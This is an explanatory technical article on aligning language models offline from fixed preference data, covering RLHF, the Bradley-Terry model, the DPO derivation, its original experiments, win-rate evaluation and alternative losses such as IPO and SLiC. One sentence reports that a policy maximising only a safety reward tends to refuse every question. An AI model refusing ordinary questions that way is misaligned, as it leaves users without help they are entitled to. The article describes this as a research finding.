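# Aligning language models offline from fixed feedback data, and judging the result by win rate

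## Preference data, policies and the fixed-feedback setting

Offline alignment trains a language model on judgements that people or other language models made before the training began. The data is a fixed set of responses to questions and instructions, with the better responses marked. Developers adjust the model until it tends to write responses like the better ones. They then usually report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a reference response from another source. The approach grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and now has many versions. These differ mainly in whether developers also fit a second model to the judgements and whether the model being trained writes new responses during training.

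### Prompts, responses and policies

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and produces another text, the response. It works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

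$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Researchers call a model seen this way a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Multiplying many token probabilities gives a very small number. For example, a response of a hundred tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $8\times10^{-31}$. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The formula also applies to any response, including one that somebody else wrote and that the policy would almost never produce. Offline methods depend on this because most of the responses they train on came from elsewhere.

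*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) gives the usual order of training as pretraining on a very large body of text, then supervised fine-tuning, then preference alignment. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts together with good responses and raise the probability of those responses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this with Reddit posts, using the short summaries that posters wrote themselves as the target responses. They point out that this training treats an invented fact and a slightly wrong synonym as the same sort of error, and that it raises the probability of every demonstration, including the poor ones. Judgements about which response is better provide information that demonstrations lack.

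Preference training usually starts from the fine-tuned model. This starting model is called the reference policy, written $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and most methods keep the trained policy close to it.

### What the feedback looks like

The most common form of feedback is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a rater has marked as better. The better one is the chosen response ($y_w$, for "win") and the other is the rejected response ($y_l$, for "lose"). *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a pair from Anthropic's dialogues in which a user wants his girlfriend to cook more. The chosen response suggests telling her how much he appreciates the work that goes into a meal. The rejected one asks whether he has tried to create "more harmonious interactions". Neither response is especially good, and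 many pairs are like this, since the label records only that a rater preferred one response to the other on one occasion.

Raters can also score each response, for example 4 out of 5 for helpfulness and 2 out of 5 for truthfulness. Scores show how much two responses differ, which a simple comparison does not. Raters can also give a single response a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Someone whose loaf fails might give a chatbot's bread recipe a thumbs down without having a second recipe to compare it with. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), most feedback in practice has this unpaired form. *KTO* (2024), which proposes a training method for it, describes such data as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences.

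Three datasets turn up again and again in experiments on offline alignment. Afzali and colleagues were still using all of them in 2026.

The Reddit TL;DR data come from the OpenAI summarisation project. Reddit users write "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") to label a summary of their own post. Stiennon and colleagues kept 123,169 posts whose authors had written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and they released 64,832 human comparisons between summaries. They trained their labellers closely and answered questions in a shared chat room. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so even careful people's judgements are quite noisy on this fairly simple task.

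Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, often called HH-RLHF, are looser in design. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two responses at every turn. For the helpfulness data the workers picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response, which then becomes the rejected one in training. The collection grew in three parts:

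- 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons on responses from an early model;
- 52,000 and 2,000 more on responses that an early reward model had selected from several samples;
- 22,000 helpfulness comparisons on models that the team retrained roughly every week.

The team largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, and workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time on average. The team also did not expect workers to check facts, and the workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A policy that fits these data well may learn the same preference.

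In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced human raters with a model because money, time and the raters' knowledge limit human feedback. They gathered 63,967 instructions, drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 language models, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Most experimenters use a version of the data that the makers of the chat model Zephyr converted into pairs. As *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, the chosen response in each pair is the one with the highest GPT-4 score, and the rejected response is picked at random from the other three. The same paper calls training on these pairs distillation from more capable models, which seems right. A good result on UltraFeedback is evidence that a policy has moved towards the kind of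 responses GPT-4 scored highly in 2023, and only indirect evidence about what people prefer.

### From comparisons to rewards

A pile of comparisons does not yet give a policy anything to maximise. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a single number for how good it is, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

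$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a one-half chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 is preferred about 95% of the time. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only differences between rewards matter here.

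*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example that shows how much the formula assumes. Suppose raters prefer response A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The formula puts A ahead of B by $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$ and B ahead of C by $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$, so A must lead C by about 1.25, which means raters must prefer A to C 77.8% of the time. Real raters may prefer A to C at a different rate, or even prefer C to A if they weigh different qualities in each comparison. Giving each response a single score cannot represent such a cycle.

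Still, the assumption often works well enough. Bai and colleagues checked whether score differences from their reward models predicted how often people preferred one response to another. The predictions were very well calibrated for models trained on helpfulness data alone, and slightly under-confident for models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data together.

### The objective, and what beta does

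With a reward in hand, the standard aim is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and it uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

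$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. If the reference policy assigns probability 0.5 to each of two responses and the trained policy assigns them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37. It is an average over responses from the trained policy, so estimating it directly requires sampling from that policy, which some offline methods never do.

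The number $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between reward and movement. One can solve the problem exactly on paper, and the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by one unit, the better one gets about 52% of their combined probability at $\beta=10$ and 73% at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.1$, the value Xiong and colleagues use in their experiments, the odds are about 22,000 to one in favor of the better one.

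Setting $\beta$ to zero would remove the penalty and leave the policy to maximise reward alone. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are meaningful. Xiong and colleagues add that a policy that only maximises a safety reward tends to refuse every question. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also uses the divergence as a budget in its experiments, comparing how well each method performs at the same divergence.

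The classic procedure pursues this objective in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the preference pairs. Stiennon and colleagues took their fine-tuned summariser, added a layer that outputs a single number, and minimised $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$ averaged over the pairs. This loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Developers then optimise the policy against the reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores the whole response, the penalty is subtracted from the score, and PPO adjusts the policy's parameters to favour responses that did better than a separate value network predicted. The cycle repeats with fresh responses from the updated policy. "RLHF" without qualification usually means this procedure.

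### Two meanings of "offline"

In this literature, "offline" can mean that training receives no new judgements or that it uses no new responses. Xiong and colleagues use the first meaning, under which PPO with a fixed reward model is offline because it collects no new judgements from human raters. The same algorithm is online for Tang and colleagues, who use the second meaning, because the policy keeps generating responses. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the terms have no agreed definition and, for simplicity, classifies RLHF as online. Stiennon and colleagues describe their own project as offline because the labels arrived in large batches, although they kept sending new summaries to labellers.

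Here "offline training" means training on a fixed set of responses and judgements, with no sampling from the policy. "Fixed feedback" means only that nobody adds judgements. Keeping the two apart gives four cases:

| Kind of training | New responses from the policy? | New judgements? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training on the pairs | No | No |
| Offline training on a reward model's scores | No | No |
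| Online training against a reward model fitted to the fixed pairs | Yes | No |
| Online training with fresh human feedback | Yes | Yes |

*Zephyr* (2023) trained a seven-billion-parameter model directly on the UltraFeedback pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The policy generated no responses during that stage. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) also train offline, but they fit a separate preference model to the pairs and train the policy to match its probabilities, so a close call can enter training as 0.6 instead of a certain win.

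Two-stage RLHF with PPO counts as online training against a reward model, provided the reward model is trained on the fixed pairs. So does iterative training, in which the policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model ranks them and the policy trains on the result, for a few rounds. For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues gave crowdworkers updated models and collected new comparisons of those models' responses. Of the four cases, only this kind of training leaves the fixed-feedback setting.

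Comparisons in the fixed-feedback setting need to be checked for outside feedback. A reward model trained on a large outside collection of preferences adds judgements that are not available when training directly on the original pairs, as does a strong commercial model that scores new responses during training. Zhang and colleagues separate such experiments from those in which both methods start from the same data, and note that the method with more feedback should be expected to have an advantage. Many published comparisons are hard to interpret because the methods did not have the same feedback.

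### Why people accept the restriction

The main reasons for not collecting new judgements are that human feedback is expensive and that some of it can't be collected again under the same conditions. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) describes RLHF as a naturally online problem that practitioners turn into an offline one because asking humans about every response costs too much. Bai and colleagues note that their pool of crowdworkers changed over the project and that its quality probably improved, so a new batch of labels would reflect different raters as well as different responses. Clicks from users of a product that has since changed can't be reproduced either.

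Training without new responses is simpler and takes less computation. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that direct methods avoid both computationally intensive sampling and a separate reward model, and turn the task into supervised learning. PPO needs a reference policy, a reward model and a value network in addition to the policy, and Xiong and colleagues warn that each of these additional models may be as large as the policy. They also call PPO unstable and sensitive to its settings. Iterative DPO is less demanding than PPO but still adds training time. Zhang and colleagues report that their offline method cut training time by about 42% compared with iterative DPO. However, offline training doesn't let a developer correct the policy on its own responses. This matters most when the dataset has poor coverage, meaning that it poorly represents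 the responses the policy might produce.

### Win rate

The win rate of a policy is the expected share of comparisons with reference responses that the policy's own responses win. In the notation above, with $p_0$ for the source of the reference responses,

$$\mathrm{WinRate}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;y_0\sim p_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big]$$

Zhang and Ranganath argue that some form of this quantity is the only evaluation that preference data alone can justify. The probability $P$ depends on the judge, which can be a person, a language model, or a reward model that the experimenters treat as the truth. The reference responses need not come from the reference policy. For example, Stiennon and colleagues used summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, with human labellers as judges. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback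 beat those summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

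## Direct preference optimization

Two-stage RLHF trains a reward model on preference pairs and then runs PPO against it, sampling new responses at every step. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows how to skip both stages. The same objective, including the KL penalty, leads to a loss that a developer can compute from the pairs, the policy and the reference policy. Many later offline methods modify DPO, so its derivation and assumptions are worth following closely.

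### From the objective to the loss

For a single prompt, the regularised objective is the average of $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the policy's own responses. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

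The denominator is the reference policy's probability for a response, scaled up or down according to the reward. These scaled values do not add up to one, so they do not yet form a probability distribution. Dividing each of them by their sum gives one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

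In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy. The first is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This is the reweighted reference policy of the previous section, with its normalising term written out.

This step assumes that the policy can become $\pi^*$, which means that training can set the probability of every response freely. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) calls such a policy class "tabular", as if the probabilities were stored in a table with a separate entry for every prompt and response. Real language models have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, and changing the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others. DPO is therefore exactly equivalent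 to two-stage RLHF only for an idealised model. The paper shows that when the policy class is not tabular, DPO can go wrong even with unlimited clean data.

The next step is to solve the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The optimal policy for a reward therefore determines that reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. This term is very hard to compute because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens.

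Preference data make it unnecessary to compute the sum, because Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences between rewards. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

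The second assumption is that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Tang and colleagues point out in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that maximising a reward presupposes that all responses can be ranked in a single order, which is much of what Bradley-Terry requires. If preferences were cyclic, there would be no reward to substitute into the formula.

What remains is ordinary statistical fitting. DPO puts the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The substitution gives each response a score:

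$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This score is the implicit reward, which is why the paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". A response has a high implicit reward if the policy is much more likely to produce it than the reference policy is, even if its absolute probability is very low.

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the predicted probabilities:

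$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\sigma(m_\theta)\big],\qquad m_\theta=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $m_\theta$ is the margin between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. It is the same logistic loss that Stiennon and colleagues used to fit their reward model, with the implicit reward in place of that model's score.

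Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function is equivalent to one in this form, as long as the reference policy gives every response positive probability. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt are equivalent because they produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Each family of equivalent functions has exactly one member in the implicit-reward form, so the substitution loses no information that the pairs could have provided. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for ranked lists of more than two responses, where the normalising term cancels in the same way.

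### The data must cover the responses that matter

The remaining assumption concerns the responses that the loss leaves out. The original objective averages over the policy's responses, while the DPO loss averages over responses in the dataset. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. If the dataset compares only A with B, a policy with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has the same loss as one with probabilities 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97, because A is twice as likely as B in both. But the second policy almost always produces C, which no rater has judged. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.94, compared with 0.20 for the first, so PPO would penalize it more, by $\beta$ times the difference.

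*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) generalises this: DPO cannot guarantee any level of performance on the regularised objective unless its data cover the whole range of possible responses. Tang and colleagues find that offline losses generally restrain the model differently from the KL penalty in the original formulation. They prove the two equivalent only at the global minimum of the loss, which training on a finite dataset may not reach.

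Rafailov and colleagues try to keep the data close to what the reference policy would produce. Ideally, the developer samples both responses in each pair from the reference policy before asking people to compare them. When the responses came from another model that is unavailable, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference policy. This makes the responses in the dataset reasonably probable under the reference policy, but it does not add new ones.

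*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) claims that DPO also has a hidden assumption that the optimal policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The derivation needs only the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one to be higher than under the reference policy, which a higher reward ensures. The optimal policy can still favour the rejected response. Suppose the reference policy is 1,000 times as likely to produce the rejected response, the chosen response's reward is higher by 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen response by $e^{5}$, or about 148, so it still favours the rejected response by almost seven to one. This is a good reason to start from a decent reference policy, but it does not show a difference between DPO and two-stage RLHF, because both have the same optimum.

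### What training does to each pair

The gradient of the loss shows how a pair changes the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, so the second bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair more wrongly. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. Once the policy ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, that pair has little further effect, while a pair it ranks wrongly has a weight above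 one half.

The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with "unlikelihood" training, which raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. Unlikelihood training produced summaries of Reddit posts that consisted mostly of the word "when", repeated dozens of times. They attribute this to lowering probabilities without constraint, because the objective keeps improving as a rejected response becomes less likely, even long after the policy has stopped producing it.

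For each pair, a training step needs the log-probabilities of both responses under both the policy and the reference policy. The reference policy never changes, so a developer can calculate its log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of an online course on RLHF that this reduces peak memory by about 50%. The loss takes only a few lines of code.

### A worked example

Suppose that $\beta=0.1$ and the reference policy gives both responses in a pair a log-probability of −50. After some training, the policy's log-probability has risen to −48 for the chosen response and fallen to −55 for the rejected one.

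| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference policy | −50 | −50 |
| Log-probability under the trained policy | −48 | −55 |
| Implicit reward | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 |

Before training, the margin between the implicit rewards was zero, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the chosen response was 0.5 and the loss was $-\log 0.5\approx0.693$. The margin is now $0.2-(-0.5)=0.7$, so the predicted chance is $\sigma(0.7)\approx0.67$ and the loss has fallen to $-\log 0.67\approx0.40$. The pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.33.

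The policy has changed more than the predicted preference suggests. The chosen response is about 7 times as probable as before and the rejected one about 150 times less probable, so the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of roughly 1,100. With $\beta=0.1$, this corresponds to only a mild predicted preference. To predict a 90% preference, the gap between the two changes in log-probability would have to reach about 22 instead of 7. With $\beta=1$, a gap of 7 would correspond to a predicted preference of 99.9%, and the pair would hardly affect the policy any more. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move a long way from the reference policy, as it does in the original objective.

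The loss depends only on the margin, so it would be the same if the two log-probabilities had fallen to −53 and −60. In real training runs, the probability of the chosen response often does fall.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks in 2023, with models of up to six billion parameters. Later comparisons with PPO used larger models and tuned PPO better, so the 2023 results are mainly of historical interest, but they set the pattern for how people evaluate offline methods.

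The first task was to continue the opening words of an IMDb film review so that the review came out positive. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the team could measure reward directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a small language model, on film reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and made six pairs from each set. The classifier's scores determined which continuation in each pair was better, so the labels had none of the noise of human judgements.

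They then made 22 training runs with different methods and settings, including DPO with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 5. Every 100 steps they measured each policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that used the classifier's scores in place of a fitted reward model. That version was maximising the same objective with the true reward, so it must have done worse because these PPO runs optimised the objective less well. The result does not show that preference pairs contain more information than a reward model.

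The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using the human comparisons from the TL;DR dataset. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared their summaries with the posters' own at sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one.

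DPO won about 61% of comparisons at temperature 0, while PPO's best result, also at temperature 0, was 57%. As the temperature rose, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base GPT-J model, while DPO's fell much less. DPO's best win rate was also higher than that of best-of-N sampling, in which the fine-tuned model writes N summaries and a reward model picks one. The team used $\beta=0.5$ here and did little to tune it. Stiennon and colleagues also reported 61%, but their judges were people, so the two figures are not comparable.

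The same policies then summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which neither had seen in training. At temperature 0, DPO won 36% of comparisons against the summaries supplied with the articles, and PPO won 26%. At temperature 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. DPO kept its advantage over PPO on the news articles, though both policies lost most of their comparisons.

For the third task, single-turn dialogue, the team used Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on the chosen responses and then applied DPO. They compared the policy's answers with the chosen responses in the test set, so a win rate above 50% means the judge preferred the policy's answers more often than the ones crowdworkers had picked. DPO was the only method requiring modest computation to exceed 50%, and it matched or exceeded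 best-of-128 sampling.

This is weaker evidence about PPO than it may appear, because the team used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. They had tested a publicly available PPO model trained on the same data but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the untrained Pythia model. Beating the chosen responses is also not always hard, since some are wrong. One test prompt asks what 7 plus 2 is, and the crowdworker's chosen response is "11". The DPO model answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method", but GPT-4 gave the win to "11", calling it accurate.

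#### Checking GPT-4 against people

Because the evaluation relied heavily on GPT-4's judgments, the team recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students with a technical background, to judge pairs of Reddit summaries. Each pair contained a summary from one of three sources and a summary from PPO at temperature 0. GPT-4 judged the same pairs using two prompts. Under the simple prompt, it was told to choose the summary that better captured the important points, and under the concise prompt, it was also told to penalise unimportant detail.

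| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | DPO, temperature 0.25 | Fine-tuned model, temperature 0.25 | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Agreement, GPT-4 (concise) with people | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement, people with each other | 65% | not measured | 87% |

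GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and it ranked the three sources in the same order. This is decent support for using GPT-4 to rank methods, but weaker support for trusting its percentages. People gave the fine-tuned model a win rate 11 points higher than GPT-4 did with the concise prompt. With the simple prompt, DPO even lost to PPO, because GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people do. The team used the concise prompt for the main results because its verdicts were closer to the human ones.

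The human result for DPO comes from 272 judgements, so its margin of error is about six percentage points either way, and somewhat more because two people judged most of the pairs. People probably preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### How DPO spread

The paper appeared in May 2023. Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF with open models. People didn't find data and settings that made DPO work well until about the autumn. The first prominent success was *Zephyr*, which Hugging Face built from the open model Mistral 7B. The team fine-tuned Mistral on about 200,000 synthetic dialogues, then ran DPO with $\beta=0.1$. A run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors.

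Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to two-turn questions. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with RLHF, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model, Zephyr's win rate was 90.6% and Llama 2 Chat's was 92.7%. GPT-4 had also scored the training data, and the Zephyr team warn that GPT-4 tends to favour models trained on its own output.

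In their tests of each stage, DPO without prior fine-tuning had a win rate of only 31% on AlpacaEval, partly because the model never learned the chat format. Fine-tuning alone gave 85.7%, and adding one pass of DPO over the data gave 86.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. The same pass raised the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 7.00. The best model came from three passes, even though the policy already ranked every training pair correctly after the first.

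Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, then applied Zephyr's settings to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters to make the Tülu 2 family. They describe training the largest as the first stable use of DPO at that scale. DPO raised that model's AlpacaEval win rate from 86.6% to 95.1% and its MT-Bench score from 7.49 to 7.89. Its scores on knowledge and reasoning tests changed little, but its score on a multilingual question-answering test fell from 53.6 to 35.8, probably because the training data were mostly in English. Its answers also became about 40% longer, and a judge that prefers long answers will reward this whether or not the content has improved.

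Developers now tend to use DPO as one of several training stages. *Tulu 3* (2024) applies it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, in models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Newer open models such as Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 also use DPO or a mixture that includes it. Lambert regards it as a path to "a good/solid model, but not to the best model", since most large laboratories have the engineering resources to run methods with higher peak performance.

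## Other loss functions for preference pairs and single ratings

DPO's logistic loss follows from the Bradley-Terry model, but a developer can apply other functions to the same margin between implicit rewards. Researchers have proposed many alternative losses since 2023, usually reporting that the new loss beats DPO. Some change only the function applied to the margin, while others drop the reference policy, skip the separate fine-tuning stage or don't require pairs.

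### One margin, several curves

Let $\rho_\theta=m_\theta/\beta$ be DPO's margin without the factor $\beta$. It is the change in the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang and colleagues write a family of offline losses as $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[f(\beta\rho_\theta)]$, where $f$ is a convex function with a negative slope at zero, so training begins by making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

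The candidates for $f$ come from binary classification. Small changes to a classifier's parameters usually leave its number of mistakes the same, so that number provides no useful gradient for training. Statisticians instead minimise a convex substitute for it. Logistic regression uses the same function as DPO, least squares uses the same function as identity preference optimisation (IPO), and support vector machines use the same hinge function as sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). The table gives the value and slope of each function at three margins $m=\beta\rho_\theta$.

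| Loss | $f(m)$ | $m=0$ | $m=0.5$ | $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | 0.69, slope −0.50 | 0.47, slope −0.38 | 0.13, slope −0.12 |
| Squared (IPO) | $(m-1)^2$ | 1, slope −2 | 0.25, slope −1 | 1, slope +2 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | $\max(0,1-m)$ | 1, slope −1 | 0.5, slope −1 | 0, slope 0 |

Training widens the margin as long as the slope of the loss is negative. At a margin of 2, DPO still widens it a little, SLiC does not change it, and IPO narrows it back towards 1.

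The smooth losses differ much less close to the reference policy. Tang and colleagues expand the loss around $\rho_\theta=0$ and find a term that favours the chosen response and a penalty on $\rho_\theta^2$, the same two terms as in the squared loss. The ratio $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$ sets the relative strength of the penalty. It is 1 for the squared loss and one half for the logistic loss, so DPO with $\beta=0.1$ starts out like the squared loss with $\beta=0.05$. Using the same $\beta$ for two losses therefore doesn't give them the same regularization strength.

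### IPO and the problem of unanimous preferences

Suppose raters prefer response A to response B every time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 100% preference requires an infinite difference in reward, so the DPO loss keeps falling as $\rho_\theta$ grows and never reaches a minimum. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller $\rho_\theta$ is enough to predict a given preference, but the loss would still fall further if the policy stopped producing B entirely. The penalty for leaving the reference policy, which $\beta$ was supposed to control, therefore doesn't affect the end point.

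This is common in fixed data because most pairs have only one label, so the preferred response has won every recorded comparison. In practice, short training runs and parameters shared between pairs keep the margins finite.

IPO avoids the problem because the squared loss has its minimum at a finite margin. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) gives the margin that minimizes each loss when a share $\eta$ of raters prefers A. This margin is $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ for the logistic loss and $2\eta-1$ for the squared loss. As $\eta$ rises from 60% to 90% to 99%, the logistic margin rises from 0.41 to 2.2 to 4.6, and at 100% it is infinite. The squared margin rises from 0.2 to 0.8 to 0.98, and at 100% it is 1. The hinge loss has its minimum at a margin of 1 for any majority, so its target is finite but doesn't depend on the size of the majority.

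Tang and colleagues illustrate the difference with three responses, a uniform reference policy and perfectly consistent labels. The logistic loss tends to move all the probability onto the best response, while the squared and hinge losses leave some on the others. They add that real preferences are almost never this consistent, and that the logistic loss behaves reasonably well on real data.

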